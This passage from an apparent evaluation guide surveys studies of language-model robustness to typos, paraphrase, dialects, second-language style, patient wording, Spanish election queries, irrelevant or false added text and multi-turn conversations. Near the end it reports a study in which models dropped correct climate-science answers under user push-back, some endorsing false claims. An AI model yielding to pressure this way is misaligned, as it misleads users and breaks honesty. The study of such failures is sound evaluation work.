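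Real messages often contain several kinds of irregularities at once. Romanou and colleagues tested pairs of changes on Qwen3 8B with MMLU questions. Some pairs lowered accuracy by about 45%, far more than either change alone. The order of the two changes also affected the result, and the second change rarely reversed the loss from the first. These results show that combinations need testing, but they come from one small model on one benchmark, so they don't predict how much accuracy a larger model would lose.

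### Whether reasoning or cleaning helps

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering may notice a misspelling and work out the intended word, but the benefit looks small so far. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 on typos, missing short words and extra spaces. The average loss was 2.79 points without written-out reasoning and 2.38 with it. These losses are not directly comparable with Claude's larger losses in the main results, because this analysis left out questions whose answers a script could not extract.

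Zhu and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-5.4, released in 2026. They changed 10% of the words in questions from four tests and compared the model's performance with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high.

| GPT-5.4 | Clean accuracy | Loss from wrong keys | Loss from swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 90.8% | 9.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Reasoning high | 90.5% | 14.7 points | 8.7 points |

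Zhu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning carries early misreadings forward. However, their study used only 100 questions from each test, so each average has a sampling error of about two points. The Claude comparison covered more than 80,000 questions, so the small benefit it showed is better supported, at least for that model. The GPT-5.4 result is still a good reason to test a product at the reasoning setting its users will have.

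Correcting the input first is also unreliable. In tests by Zhu and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, a spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to wrong-key typos on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. It lowered accuracy further on swapped letters, because it sometimes replaced a misspelling with the wrong real word. Having the model repair the text cut accuracy on the same questions from 73% to 13%, because the model rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on. An evaluator should therefore test the whole product, including any cleaning step, on both clean and misspelt messages.

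### Paraphrases and individual answers

Brittlebench's losses from paraphrase were small, but Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found much more change when they looked at individual questions in *Same Question, Different Answers*, published in July. They tested 13 models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4.1 and six sizes of Qwen3, on two sets of factual questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two of maths problems (GSM8K and MATH-500). The models wrote their own answers, with random word choice turned off. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and a filter removed any that shared too many words with the original.

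Average accuracy mostly changed by 0 to 5 points, and never by more than 7.3. On GSM8K, every model lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points.

Faghih and colleagues then compared the result on each original question with the most common result across all its wordings. The two differed for up to 23% of questions. The table gives the figures for GPT-4.1. The last column counts questions on which at least two wordings led to different results.

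| Test | Accuracy on original wording | Average accuracy over all wordings | Most common result differs from original | Any disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 4.9% | 7.7% |

Here too, changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right can cancel out. Qwen3 1.7B had an accuracy of 16.9% on TruthfulQA whether Faghih and colleagues counted the original result for each question or the most common one, but the two results differed on 23.1% of the questions.

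Some of these differences are not flips between correct and incorrect. The factual tests also had a "not attempted" category, so a model that switched from guessing to declining to answer counted as changing. Qwen3 0.6B got almost no questions right on SimpleQA, yet its result changed on 9.1% of them. On the maths tests, where an answer is either right or wrong, the highest rate of change was 23.3%, for Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest model in the study.

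Within the Qwen3 family, results changed less often for larger models and for models that reasoned at length before answering. That agrees with the small benefit Romanou and colleagues found for Claude.

For some models, any-correct accuracy was about 30 points above accuracy on the original wording. Faghih and colleagues interpret this gap as knowledge that the model has but retrieves only with certain wordings. Some of the gap could also be luck, since a guessing model has more chances to be right when it is tested on more wordings.

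They tried to close the gap by having models paraphrase each question before answering it. This raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models on a sample of SimpleQA. But GPT-3.5's correct answers rose only from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its incorrect answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, mainly because it declined fewer questions. Paraphrasing would therefore make GPT-3.5 worse for a product where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

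### Whether the ranking of models changes

Many people use benchmarks to choose between models, so the ranking can matter more than the scores. Two large studies seem to disagree about how stable the ranking is. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each with five paraphrases. Most models did worse on the paraphrases, but their ranking hardly changed. On MMLU, 28 models scored lower, 5 stayed about the same and 1 improved. Romanou and colleagues, by contrast, found that a single change altered the ranking of their six open models in 63% of cases.

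Part of the disagreement comes from how they measured it. The 63% counts any change of order, even if two neighbours swap places and the rest stay put. Lunardi and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. If $D$ pairs among $n$ models change order, and there are no ties,

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{4D}{n(n-1)}.$$

They report tau values above 0.9 on every benchmark. With 34 models there are 561 pairs, so a tau of 0.9 means that 28 pairs have changed order. A ranking can therefore be stable by this measure and still count as changed in the other study.

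The kind of change matters as well. Suppose model A leads model B by $g$ points on clean questions, and a change costs them $d_A$ and $d_B$ points. Model B overtakes if

$$d_A - d_B > g.$$

A change that lowers every model's score by the same amount does not change their ranking, however large the drop. In Brittlebench, Qwen3 8B led Qwen3 4B by 2.8 points on clean questions and by 2.4 after the freest kind of paraphrase, but Qwen3 8B fell 6.5 points behind when Romanou and colleagues padded the prompt with quotation marks. Lunardi and colleagues tested only paraphrases, which affect models more evenly than padding does.

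Whether paraphrasing changes a ranking also depends on how close the models' scores are. Llama 3.3 70B led Llama 3.1 70B by only 1.7 points on Brittlebench's clean questions, and all three kinds of paraphrase reversed the order. Lunardi and colleagues compared 34 models with average scores from 24% to 87%, so many pairs were too far apart for a paraphrase to reverse their order. They also ranked the models by the median over 1,000 random mixtures of wordings, which reduces the effect of any wording that favors one model.

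*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, shows that changing the prompt can reorder models with similar scores. It compares 15 models on three versions of the prompt, from general to specific. For a typical model, the choice of prompt moved the overall score by 14% of the gap between the best and worst models. Some models moved by up to seven places, and those in the middle of the ranking often swapped places, but the top and bottom groups stayed apart. The more specific prompts also raised average scores, so they may have given the models extra help as well as different wording.

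Changes in layout and spelling can also affect how models rank. In each of two pairs of models that Sclar and colleagues examined, a model that led by at least two points in one layout trailed by at least two points in a second layout about 14% of the time. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) tested three models on legal questions with a typo in every second, third or fourth word. Some models' scores fell more than others', enough that their ranking might change, though the paper calls this evidence preliminary. It also cites work from 2024 in which small changes to multiple-choice tests moved models by up to eight places on a leaderboard.

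A buyer can therefore trust a 20-point lead to survive most rewording. If two models are only two points apart, the buyer should compare them again using the planned product's layout and questions worded the way its users would write them.

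## Testing different speakers, dialects and languages

Good results on typos are weak evidence that a model will work well for dialect speakers, second-language writers, patients or people who mix two languages. Their English differs from exam English in regular ways that random typos don't reproduce. For example, when a Glasgow pupil asks "Whit's 12 gonnae cost us?", the words and grammar follow the rules of a dialect, and a script that swaps letters at random would almost never produce them.

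| Difference | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect grammar | Verb forms, pronouns, word order | "He speak English" |
| Dialect vocabulary | Whole words | "Hot press" for a linen closet, in Ireland |
| Second-language English | Articles, agreement, word order | "Shop sell 3 pencil for £2. How much cost 12 pencil?" |
| Mixed languages | The language, partway through | "Pencils are 3 for £2. ¿Cuánto cuestan 12?" |
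| Lay vocabulary | Technical terms | "Blood thinner" for anticoagulant |
| Register | Tone and formality | "ok wow so pencils are like 3 for £2?? what's 12" |

The correct answer to the same text can also depend on the speaker's dialect. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who tells a shopping agent to buy red pants. An American customer wants trousers, while a British customer wants underwear. An evaluator therefore has to decide which dialect the speaker uses before reusing an answer key.

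### Rules, model rewriting and speakers

The easiest way to get dialect questions is to convert existing ones by program. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) provides 189 grammar rules for 50 dialects of English, drawing on eWAVE, a database in which linguists record the grammatical features of English varieties. The program finds text that matches a rule's pattern and rewrites it. It applies a feature every time if it is obligatory in the dialect, 60% of the time if it is fairly common and 30% if it is rare. The rules are designed to preserve meaning, so the answer key still works, and an evaluator can switch on one rule at a time to see which constructions cause errors.

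Small mistakes add up when a conversion applies several rules. Native speakers found that each rule they checked was more than 81% accurate, and most were above 95%. But on questions from a reading-comprehension test, only 82.7% of the conversions into Chicano English were correct, and 66.1% of those into Indian English, which triggers more rules per question. If eight independent edits are each right 95% of the time, all eight are right only 66% of the time.

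The rules changed 85.4% of the questions for Indian English but only 21.6% for Chicano English. If a model loses ten points on the changed questions, its overall score falls by 8.5 points on the Indian English test and 2.2 on the Chicano English test. Evaluators should therefore score the changed questions separately.

Multi-VALUE doesn't change vocabulary, and the database it draws on, eWAVE, may not match current usage. Oh and colleagues asked native speakers, including dialect experts, to rate how common each eWAVE feature is in their own dialect, and the ratings matched the database for only 34% of features. An earlier tool that relied on eWAVE produced an Irish English question beginning "Thou have any tips", which Irish annotators considered archaic.

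A language model can also change vocabulary and spelling with little extra effort, but it may write a caricature of the dialect. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) includes a conversion prompt with 13 rules for African American English, one of which turns "get inside!" into "Get yo'ass inside!". If a model does worse on such questions, the cause may be the rudeness rather than the dialect. Conversion can also change the meaning. Oh and colleagues traced one fault to a guideline whose example turned "She visited the museum yesterday" into "She has visited the museum". Models that followed it dropped dates from other sentences, which would invalidate any question that depends on a date.

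Filtering the rewrites adds another distortion. *EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite 12 test sets into five dialects, then discarded rewrites that were too close to the original, which left unusually heavy dialect. The results, for models from 2024, were mixed. DeepSeek-v3 scored 89.5% on the school maths problems of GSM8K in standard English and 60.9% in African American English, but the gap shrank to about six points when the model wrote out its reasoning. On one programming test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better in Chicano English than in standard English.

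Speakers of a dialect can rewrite test questions themselves. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), speakers of African American English rewrote more than 1,200 reasoning questions, and other people checked that the new versions sounded natural and kept the task intact. Oh and colleagues consider this method effective but too expensive for large test sets.

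Dialect rewrites still need checking, even when people from the region write them. Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, recruited people from six regions and had two reviewers assess each rewrite. The reviewers fully approved the meaning of 72.1% of rewrites and the dialect of 58.4%. They rejected the meaning of only 6.5% and the dialect of only 5.0%, and rated the rest as partly acceptable. People may also use more or less dialect when rewriting an exam sentence than they would in their own messages.

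### Accuracy in six Vietnamese dialects

The Vietnamese benchmark contains 400 questions in standard Vietnamese, each with six dialect versions. It tests reading comprehension, multiple-choice question answering, emotion recognition and judging whether one statement follows from another. On average, ten models scored 2.8 percentage points lower on the dialect versions than on the standard ones.

Tran and colleagues also measured each rewrite's perplexity, or how unpredictable it was to a small language model. A ratio of 2 in the table means the rewrite had twice the perplexity of the standard version.

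| Dialect region | Perplexity ratio | Average change, ten models | Change for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 0.93 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Southern | 1.49 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| South-Central | 1.90 | −2.4 | −0.3 |
| Thanh Hoa | 1.91 | −2.2 | −0.4 |
| Nghe An and Ha Tinh | 2.73 | −4.7 | −1.3 |
| Quang Binh to Hue | 3.33 | −6.2 | −1.9 |

The more unexpected dialects generally caused larger losses. An evaluator with a limited budget could use a small model this way to decide which dialects to test first. The pattern is much weaker for GPT-4o, whose largest loss was on Southern Vietnamese, but a two-point change is only about eight of 400 questions.

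Reporting only the overall loss of 2.8 points would hide most of the loss for someone from Quang Binh. However, Tran and colleagues chose questions rich in words that vary by region, so a random sample would probably show smaller losses. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other nine models have at most 9 billion parameters, so these results are a poor guide to the strongest current models.

### Second-language style combined with typos

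People who write in a second language also make typos. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (April 2026), Liu, Yang and colleagues tested whether the separate effects of second-language style and typos predict their combined effect. They gave four models every question in four versions: clean, in second-language style, with typos, and with both. They produced the second-language versions with *Trans-EnV* (2025), which uses a language model to apply grammatical features typical of learners. They chose its beginner level and eight first languages, including Arabic, French and Spanish.

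If $\Delta$ is the loss from the clean score, the interaction between the two changes is

$$\delta = (\Delta_{\text{style}} + \Delta_{\text{typo}}) - \Delta_{\text{both}}.$$

The combined loss equals the sum of the separate losses if $\delta$ is zero (additive effects), is smaller than the sum if $\delta$ is positive (subadditive), and is larger if $\delta$ is negative (superadditive). The table shows losses on GSM8K in percentage points, averaged over the eight first languages, at the heaviest of three typo levels.

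| Model | Clean accuracy | Loss from style | Loss from typos | Sum | Loss from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.8% | 19.6 | 5.8 | 25.4 | 26.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5% | 20.2 | 6.6 | 26.8 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.2% | 21.5 | 19.1 | 40.6 | 39.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 76.9% | 19.4 | 18.8 | 38.2 | 36.2 |

These effects are close to additive. For GPT-5.2, $\delta$ is −1.2 points. But on MMLU's academic questions, the effects were clearly subadditive for LLaMA-3-8B, with an average $\delta$ of +11.2 points. On AlpacaFarm, where a judge model compares each reply with a reference reply, the same model lost 9.6 points to style and 11.5 to typos but 24.4 to both, 3.3 more than the sum.

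The average $\delta$ was about +0.9 points on HellaSwag and about +1 point on IFEval, which checks whether replies obey explicit instructions such as a word limit. On MT-Bench, a two-turn conversation test marked from 0 to 5, the average was near zero, but $\delta$ was +0.12 for Qwen2.5-7B and −0.15 for DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.2 lost more from heavy typos than from second-language style on IFEval, but the reverse was true on AlpacaFarm.

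Testing two changes separately does not show how much accuracy a model loses when they occur together. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly, but gets 20 wrong when they are rewritten in a second-language style and 10 wrong when typos are added. If those 10 are among the 20, the model may get only 20 wrong with both changes. If they are different questions, it may get 30 wrong. The total may exceed 30 if the model can also answer some questions with either change alone, but not with both because the text becomes too hard to recover. Guessing also limits the combined loss. On four-option questions, random guessing gets about 25% right, so a model that has already fallen to that level has little accuracy left to lose.

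The 20-point losses from style probably overstate the difficulty that real learners face. When members of the research team compared 360 second-language rewrites with the originals, only 60% to 73% kept both the meaning and the key information, depending on the first language. GPT-5.2 and LLaMA-3-8B differ by 20 points on clean questions, yet they lost almost the same amount. Rewrites that made questions unanswerable would produce that result, because strong and weak models alike would fail on them. *Trans-EnV* reports over 90% validity for five of the six rewriting models it checked, so an evaluator who relied on that figure would have missed the problem.

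### Patients' wording and false health claims

Health questions are a good test of lay vocabulary because patients rarely use the terms used in medical exams. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (July 2026), Zhao and Yang replaced medical terms with everyday ones from a published vocabulary. Average accuracy fell by 1.4 points. When they instead placed a false health claim before the question, accuracy fell by 7.2 points, even though the prompt stated that evidence did not support the claim.

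The false claims changed 15% to 38% of Mistral-7B's answers, depending on the dataset, and 5% to 11% of Llama 3.1 8B's. The largest loss was 19 points, for Qwen2.5-7B on a task that asked whether a tweet favoured COVID-19 vaccines. That task has no evidence passage to help the model, and a claim about vaccines is easy to confuse with the tweet's own opinion.

All four models were small, and each answered only 300 questions per version. A loss of 1.4 points is about four questions, so the true loss from lay wording could be zero or several points. Swapping single terms is also a mild test, because a patient who doesn't know the word "palpitations" may describe the feeling in three sentences and leave out when it started.

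In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (2026), Joshi and colleagues tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a smaller model trained on medical text, on inputs with typos, words replaced by others that sound alike, and deleted words. Deleting words reduced performance the most. In 151 of 270 combinations of model, task, measure and error, performance improved or fell by less than 5%, while in 15 it fell by more than half.

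The 270 combinations include error rates of up to 50%, so 151 out of 270 does not estimate how often real patients would get a reliable answer. Deleting words is also a different kind of change, because it can remove information needed to answer the question. In one example, the deletion removes "icterus" from a question about a patient's "scleral icterus", a yellowing of the eyes. A model that fails may lack the information it needs, and the best response could be to ask what the patient meant.

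A language model's medical advice can change even when the medical facts in a patient's message stay the same. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered the spacing, capitals, spelling, tone or stated gender in patients' messages. They asked four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, whether each patient should manage at home, visit a clinic, or have a test or referral. Because a model's advice can also vary between runs on identical text, they measured how much more often it changed after an edit.

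On average, the models' advice about managing at home changed 7.3 points more often after a message was edited than between repeated runs. The difference was 12.9 points when the edit added "colorful" language, such as "wow" and "really". The models also told patients to manage at home when clinicians had recommended more care 4.1 points more often. Gourabathina and colleagues found no change in overall accuracy on these messages, so an average score would not have shown the shift towards less care.

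In a separate test of diagnosis, seven kinds of edit each lowered accuracy on written cases by 5 to 9 points. Oddly, using capital letters and changing gender lowered accuracy by about the same amount, and part of the loss may come from something the altered sets had in common.

Tone may also matter to a doctor, who could reasonably order a test for a patient who sounds unsure, so it helps to compare models with human readers. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) collected treatment choices from 36 medical students on 800 original and altered cases. Changes in gender and tone affected the models' choices more than the students', although the students often disagreed with one another. The students' choices changed more than the models' when GPT-4 had turned a case into a conversation or a summary. The models in both studies are now old, but a developer could use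 either method to test a current product.

### The same questions in English and Spanish

In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the non-profit Institute for Strategic Dialogue, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six AI models about voting in ten American states. They collected the answers in June 2026, with web search switched on. For ordinary questions, such as how to vote by mail, 71% of answers in English were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish.

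GPT-5.5 fell from 89% to 82%, while Meta's Muse Spark fell from 61% to 38%. With 900 answers in each language, the overall gap of 16 points is too large to attribute to chance. GPT-5.5's smaller gap is less certain because it is based on 150 answers per language and one run of each question. The states were also unusually difficult, and many had recent changes to their election rules.

About 64% of the decline came from answers that were correct at their core but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline. Outdated or false answers rose from 12% to 18%. The Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones or longer, so a word count would not have revealed the omissions.

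When a question contained a false or misleading claim about elections, the models rejected the claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. But the models directed people to an official source in 81% of English answers and 69% of Spanish ones. The size of the language gap therefore depends on what the evaluator measures.

In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) tested ten chatbots in seven languages and reported failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese. They counted both false claims and non-answers as failures, so readers cannot tell from the rate alone whether a chatbot misled people or declined to help. An evaluator should record separately whether each answer is correct, whether it omits something necessary and whether the model declined.

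Longer answers can also make a model appear less accurate. Liu, Yang and colleagues limited answers on GSM8K to 100 tokens and marked any reply without a readable answer as wrong. A model that used those tokens to work out what an oddly worded question meant could be marked wrong because it ran out before giving its answer.

The tone of a reply also needs a separate judgment. Oh and colleagues' annotators thought a model should avoid up to 90% of a dialect's grammatical features in its own replies, so answering a Glasgow pupil in standard English should not count as a failure. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini on 100 excerpts from real conversations. Being able to detect dialect features did not reliably mean that a model could use them. Neither ability shows whether a model would answer a factual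 question correctly in that dialect.

### Groups and languages with little testing

None of the studies above tested messages that switch language partway through, which many bilingual people write every day. Liu, Yang and colleagues suggest future work on these messages and on real writing by learners. Most results on dialect come from exam questions converted into dialect. Real conversations are harder to use because they seldom come with an answer key or a matching version in standard English.

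English dialects are less well covered than the number of available conversion rules suggests. Native speakers checked Ziems and colleagues' rules for only 10 of the 50 dialects, and a single annotator represented Urban African American English. The rules exclude creoles, such as Jamaican Creole, because their vocabulary differs too much from standard English.

Spanish is among the languages with the most digital text, so results in Spanish may overstate how well models handle languages with less. In their audit, Uppadhyay and colleagues found so few kinds of test in those languages that an evaluator will usually have to collect new questions.

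It is better to give speakers a situation to write about than a sentence to translate. For example, a Glasgow pupil who types a question about a picture of a price list chooses the words, the spelling and how much to explain. The evaluator can then write a standard English version of the same question and compare the model's two answers.

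## Testing added text, long conversations and tool results

A clearly worded question can still get a wrong answer because of the text around it. The Glasgow pupil might paste in a page of notes before asking about pencils. In a long conversation, the input also includes every earlier message, even the model's own replies. An agent, a model that acts through tools such as search engines and booking systems, also receives web pages and error messages.

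### Meaningless text before a question

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested the effect of adding text that could neither help nor mislead. They made up a vocabulary of random strings of three to eight letters, such as "qzdk" and "dhnypju", and combined them into ten texts of 10,000 tokens each. They placed these texts before questions from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA, SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very difficult expert questions). Each of eight models answered every question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, twice for each text.

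For question $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the share of correct answers with the added text minus the share without it. Instability is the average size of this change over all $N$ questions, ignoring its direction:

$$\text{INS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|.$$

Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the 10% of questions that lost the most. If $T$ is that group and $m$ is the number of questions in it,

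$$\text{WTD} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in T} \Delta_i.$$

Suppose a test has ten questions. The added text lowers a model's accuracy on one question from 100% to 40%, raises it on another from 30% to 90%, and leaves the other eight unchanged. Average accuracy does not change, but instability is 12 points and worst-tail degradation is 60 points.

The table gives the results for MMLU-Pro, except for the last column, which gives the highest worst-tail degradation on any of the four tests. Zhang and colleagues adjusted both measures by subtracting an estimate of what chance alone would produce.

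| Model | Clean accuracy | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation | Highest on any test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 | 27.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 | 53.2 |
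| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4% | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 | 34.4 |

GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four tests, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of GPQA questions fell by 12.2 points. Across all models and tests, instability ranged from 0.8 to 13.6 points and worst-tail degradation from 3.3 to 53.2. The lowest values come from Humanity's Last Exam, where most models answered fewer than one question in ten correctly, so their accuracy could not fall much further.

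A few average scores did change, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gaining 8.5 points on GPQA and DeepSeek-V4-Pro losing 5.9 on SimpleQA. The tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that degraded most together accounted for 88.3% of the total change.

Some of the new mistakes were on very easy questions. When asked for 22 ÷ 2 + 9, GPT-5.4 first chose the option 19, then calculated 20 in its explanation and corrected its answer. With the random strings in front of the question, it calculated 11 + 9 as 19 and kept the wrong answer. Calculation errors made up 62% of the new mistakes that Zhang and colleagues examined on MMLU-Pro, while 96% of those on SimpleQA were wrong facts.

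### What makes the instability larger or smaller

Random strings are rare in real use, so Zhang and colleagues also tried random words, random web pages, and a conversation in which the model had already answered 20 other questions. All of these made GPT-5.4's answers unstable. The earlier questions and answers caused the most instability on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, possibly because they most resembled the task. Random strings caused the highest worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro but the lowest on SimpleQA, so evaluators cannot assume that one kind of filler is always the hardest.

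Adding even ten tokens of random strings had an effect. GPT-5.4's worst-tail degradation kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after about 100. The length of the added text also changed which questions were affected. For GPT-5.4, the correlation between the changes caused by 10 tokens and by 10,000 tokens was only 0.08, so testing with short added text does not identify the questions the model will fail with long added text.

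The models in the table ran with reasoning turned off, or at its lowest setting if it could not be turned off. Low reasoning effort sharply reduced both measures for GPT-5.4 and brought it close to GPT-5.5. Raising the effort from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation further for either model. GPT-4.1 has no reasoning setting, but asking it to think step by step cut its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro and from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA. The larger numbers in the table therefore overstate the risk for a product that uses reasoning, though some questions are still badly affected.

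The affected questions differed almost completely between models. On MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Each model's weak spots are fairly stable, so random error does not explain this. When Zhang and colleagues split each model's runs on MMLU-Pro in half, the changes in one half correlated with those in the other at 0.73 on average.

An evaluator therefore cannot compile a list of fragile questions with one model and reuse it for the next. Looking for ambiguous wording does not help either, because results on ambiguous questions were no more likely to change. Results tended to change more on questions that a model answered correctly only some of the time, but the correlation was modest (0.21), and this inconsistency did not predict whether the added text would help or hurt. A developer also needs to repeat the test after further training.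 On MMLU, worst-tail degradation was 13.7 points for the base version of Qwen3.5-9B and 21.3 for the version trained to act as an assistant.

### Relevant text that is false

Added text on the same subject as the question can harm a model's answers more than random strings do, as the false health claims did in Zhao and Yang's study. *PHRBENCH* (2026), a benchmark from October, adds a passage to each of 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. One version of the passage is true, and the others each contain one false element. Comparing true and false passages is a good design because both add relevant text, so any difference in results comes mainly from the falsehood.

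Across 18 models, accuracy was an average of 7.7 points lower with false passages. GPT-5.2 fell from 61.6% to 44.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 57.5% to 48.4%. Larger models often lost more than smaller ones from the same family. For example, Qwen3 8B lost 2.2 points, the 32B version 7.5 and the 235B version 10.8. The larger models also lost a larger share of their starting scores, so the pattern isn't explained by their higher starting scores.

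One third of the designs for false passages misstate a condition of the problem. A model that relies on such a passage may be doing what a user would want, because people often add a condition after stating a question. These items resemble the pencil question with a second price in the minutes. An evaluator can avoid this difficulty by telling the model which text to trust, for instance that the price list is correct and the pasted notes may not be.

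The benchmark also records whether the model accepts the false statement, works around it, or points out the error. The model can answer correctly in all three cases. For example, a health assistant that gives the right dose but repeats a false claim about the drug would pass an accuracy test and still misinform the patient.

### Tasks revealed over several turns

Users often leave out details and supply them later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle this, using ordinary benchmark questions. In one question, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to make 60. The researchers split this question into five pieces, starting with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" A language model playing the user then revealed at most one piece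 per turn.

The correct answer is five hours, because melting reduces Jay's gain to 12 snowballs an hour. A model that answers before receiving the detail about melting will output three hours. It then has to detect that this detail changes the answer and solve the problem again.

Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. Average performance fell from 90% when the model received the whole task at once to 65% when it received the task in pieces over several turns. The paper reports the drop as 39% in its abstract and 35% in its opening figure, but a fall from 90% to 65% is a relative drop of 28%. Different ways of averaging could explain the discrepancy.

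Laban and colleagues used a control worth copying, in which they also gave the models all the pieces in a single message, as a list. If a model does well on the list but badly in the conversation, splitting the question kept the essential information, and the loss comes from spreading it over several turns. Without this control, a careless split could be mistaken for a failure of the model.

They attribute the loss mostly to unreliability, meaning a wider gap between a model's best and worst conversations on the same task. The models tended to guess missing details, propose full solutions too early and then stick to them. Performance dropped even in two-turn conversations.

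The drop persists in newer models. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in September with 627 tasks and five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The size of the drop depended on the model and the kind of task, and the models that did best on complete tasks did not always hold up best over several turns. These results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because Li and colleagues scored only the final reply, while Laban and colleagues gave the model several chances, ending the conversation as soon as it answered correctly.

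Li and colleagues then examined how much of the loss came from the models' own earlier replies. They replayed the same user messages but replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged". This raised scores by an average of only 2.7 points on a 100-point scale.

In some conversations, though, a single reply mattered a great deal. Among 237 conversations chosen because the model had done worse than on the full task, 63.7% contained at least one reply whose replacement improved the result. Some of these improvements would have happened if the conversation had simply been rerun, but in a check on some of the Qwen3-14B conversations, replacing a reply helped more than an unchanged rerun.

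*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested several ways of retrieving documents for questions that require facts from more than one source. Every method still scored lower when the question arrived in pieces, and methods that scored equally well on complete questions lost different amounts. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), models lost at least 31% of their performance over several turns, but further training recovered 75% to 100% of the gap on maths problems.

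Results from real follow-up questions are harder to interpret. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses questions that patients asked in online threads, and a judge model scores each answer. GPT-5's average score was 75.2 on the first question and 59.0 on the first follow-up, and Claude Haiku's fell from 72.3 to 51.9. The earlier conversation may have lowered the scores, or the follow-ups may be harder questions. An evaluator can separate these explanations by rewriting each follow-up as a complete question and asking it in a new conversation. If the score rises, the earlier conversation caused at least part of the drop.

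### Users who dispute an answer

A user may also disagree with the model's answer. The model should keep the answer if it is correct and change it if it is incorrect, so a test needs both cases.

| Model's answer for 12 pencils at 3 for £2 | User's next message | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| £8 | I don't think that's right. | Check and keep £8 |
| £8 | I teach maths, and it's £6. | Keep £8 and explain |
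| £6 | Twelve pencils is four lots of three. | Correct the answer to £8 |
| £8 | Sorry, they're 4 for £2 now. | Change the answer to £6 |

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a report on how well models answer questions about climate science. Researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise and finally by presenting fabricated evidence. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), every model abandoned correct answers, and some endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement. Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure.

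The eight in ten is a share of the answers that changed, not of all the correct answers that users objected to. An evaluator can therefore find most of these changes with one mild objection, which takes much less work than a long argument.

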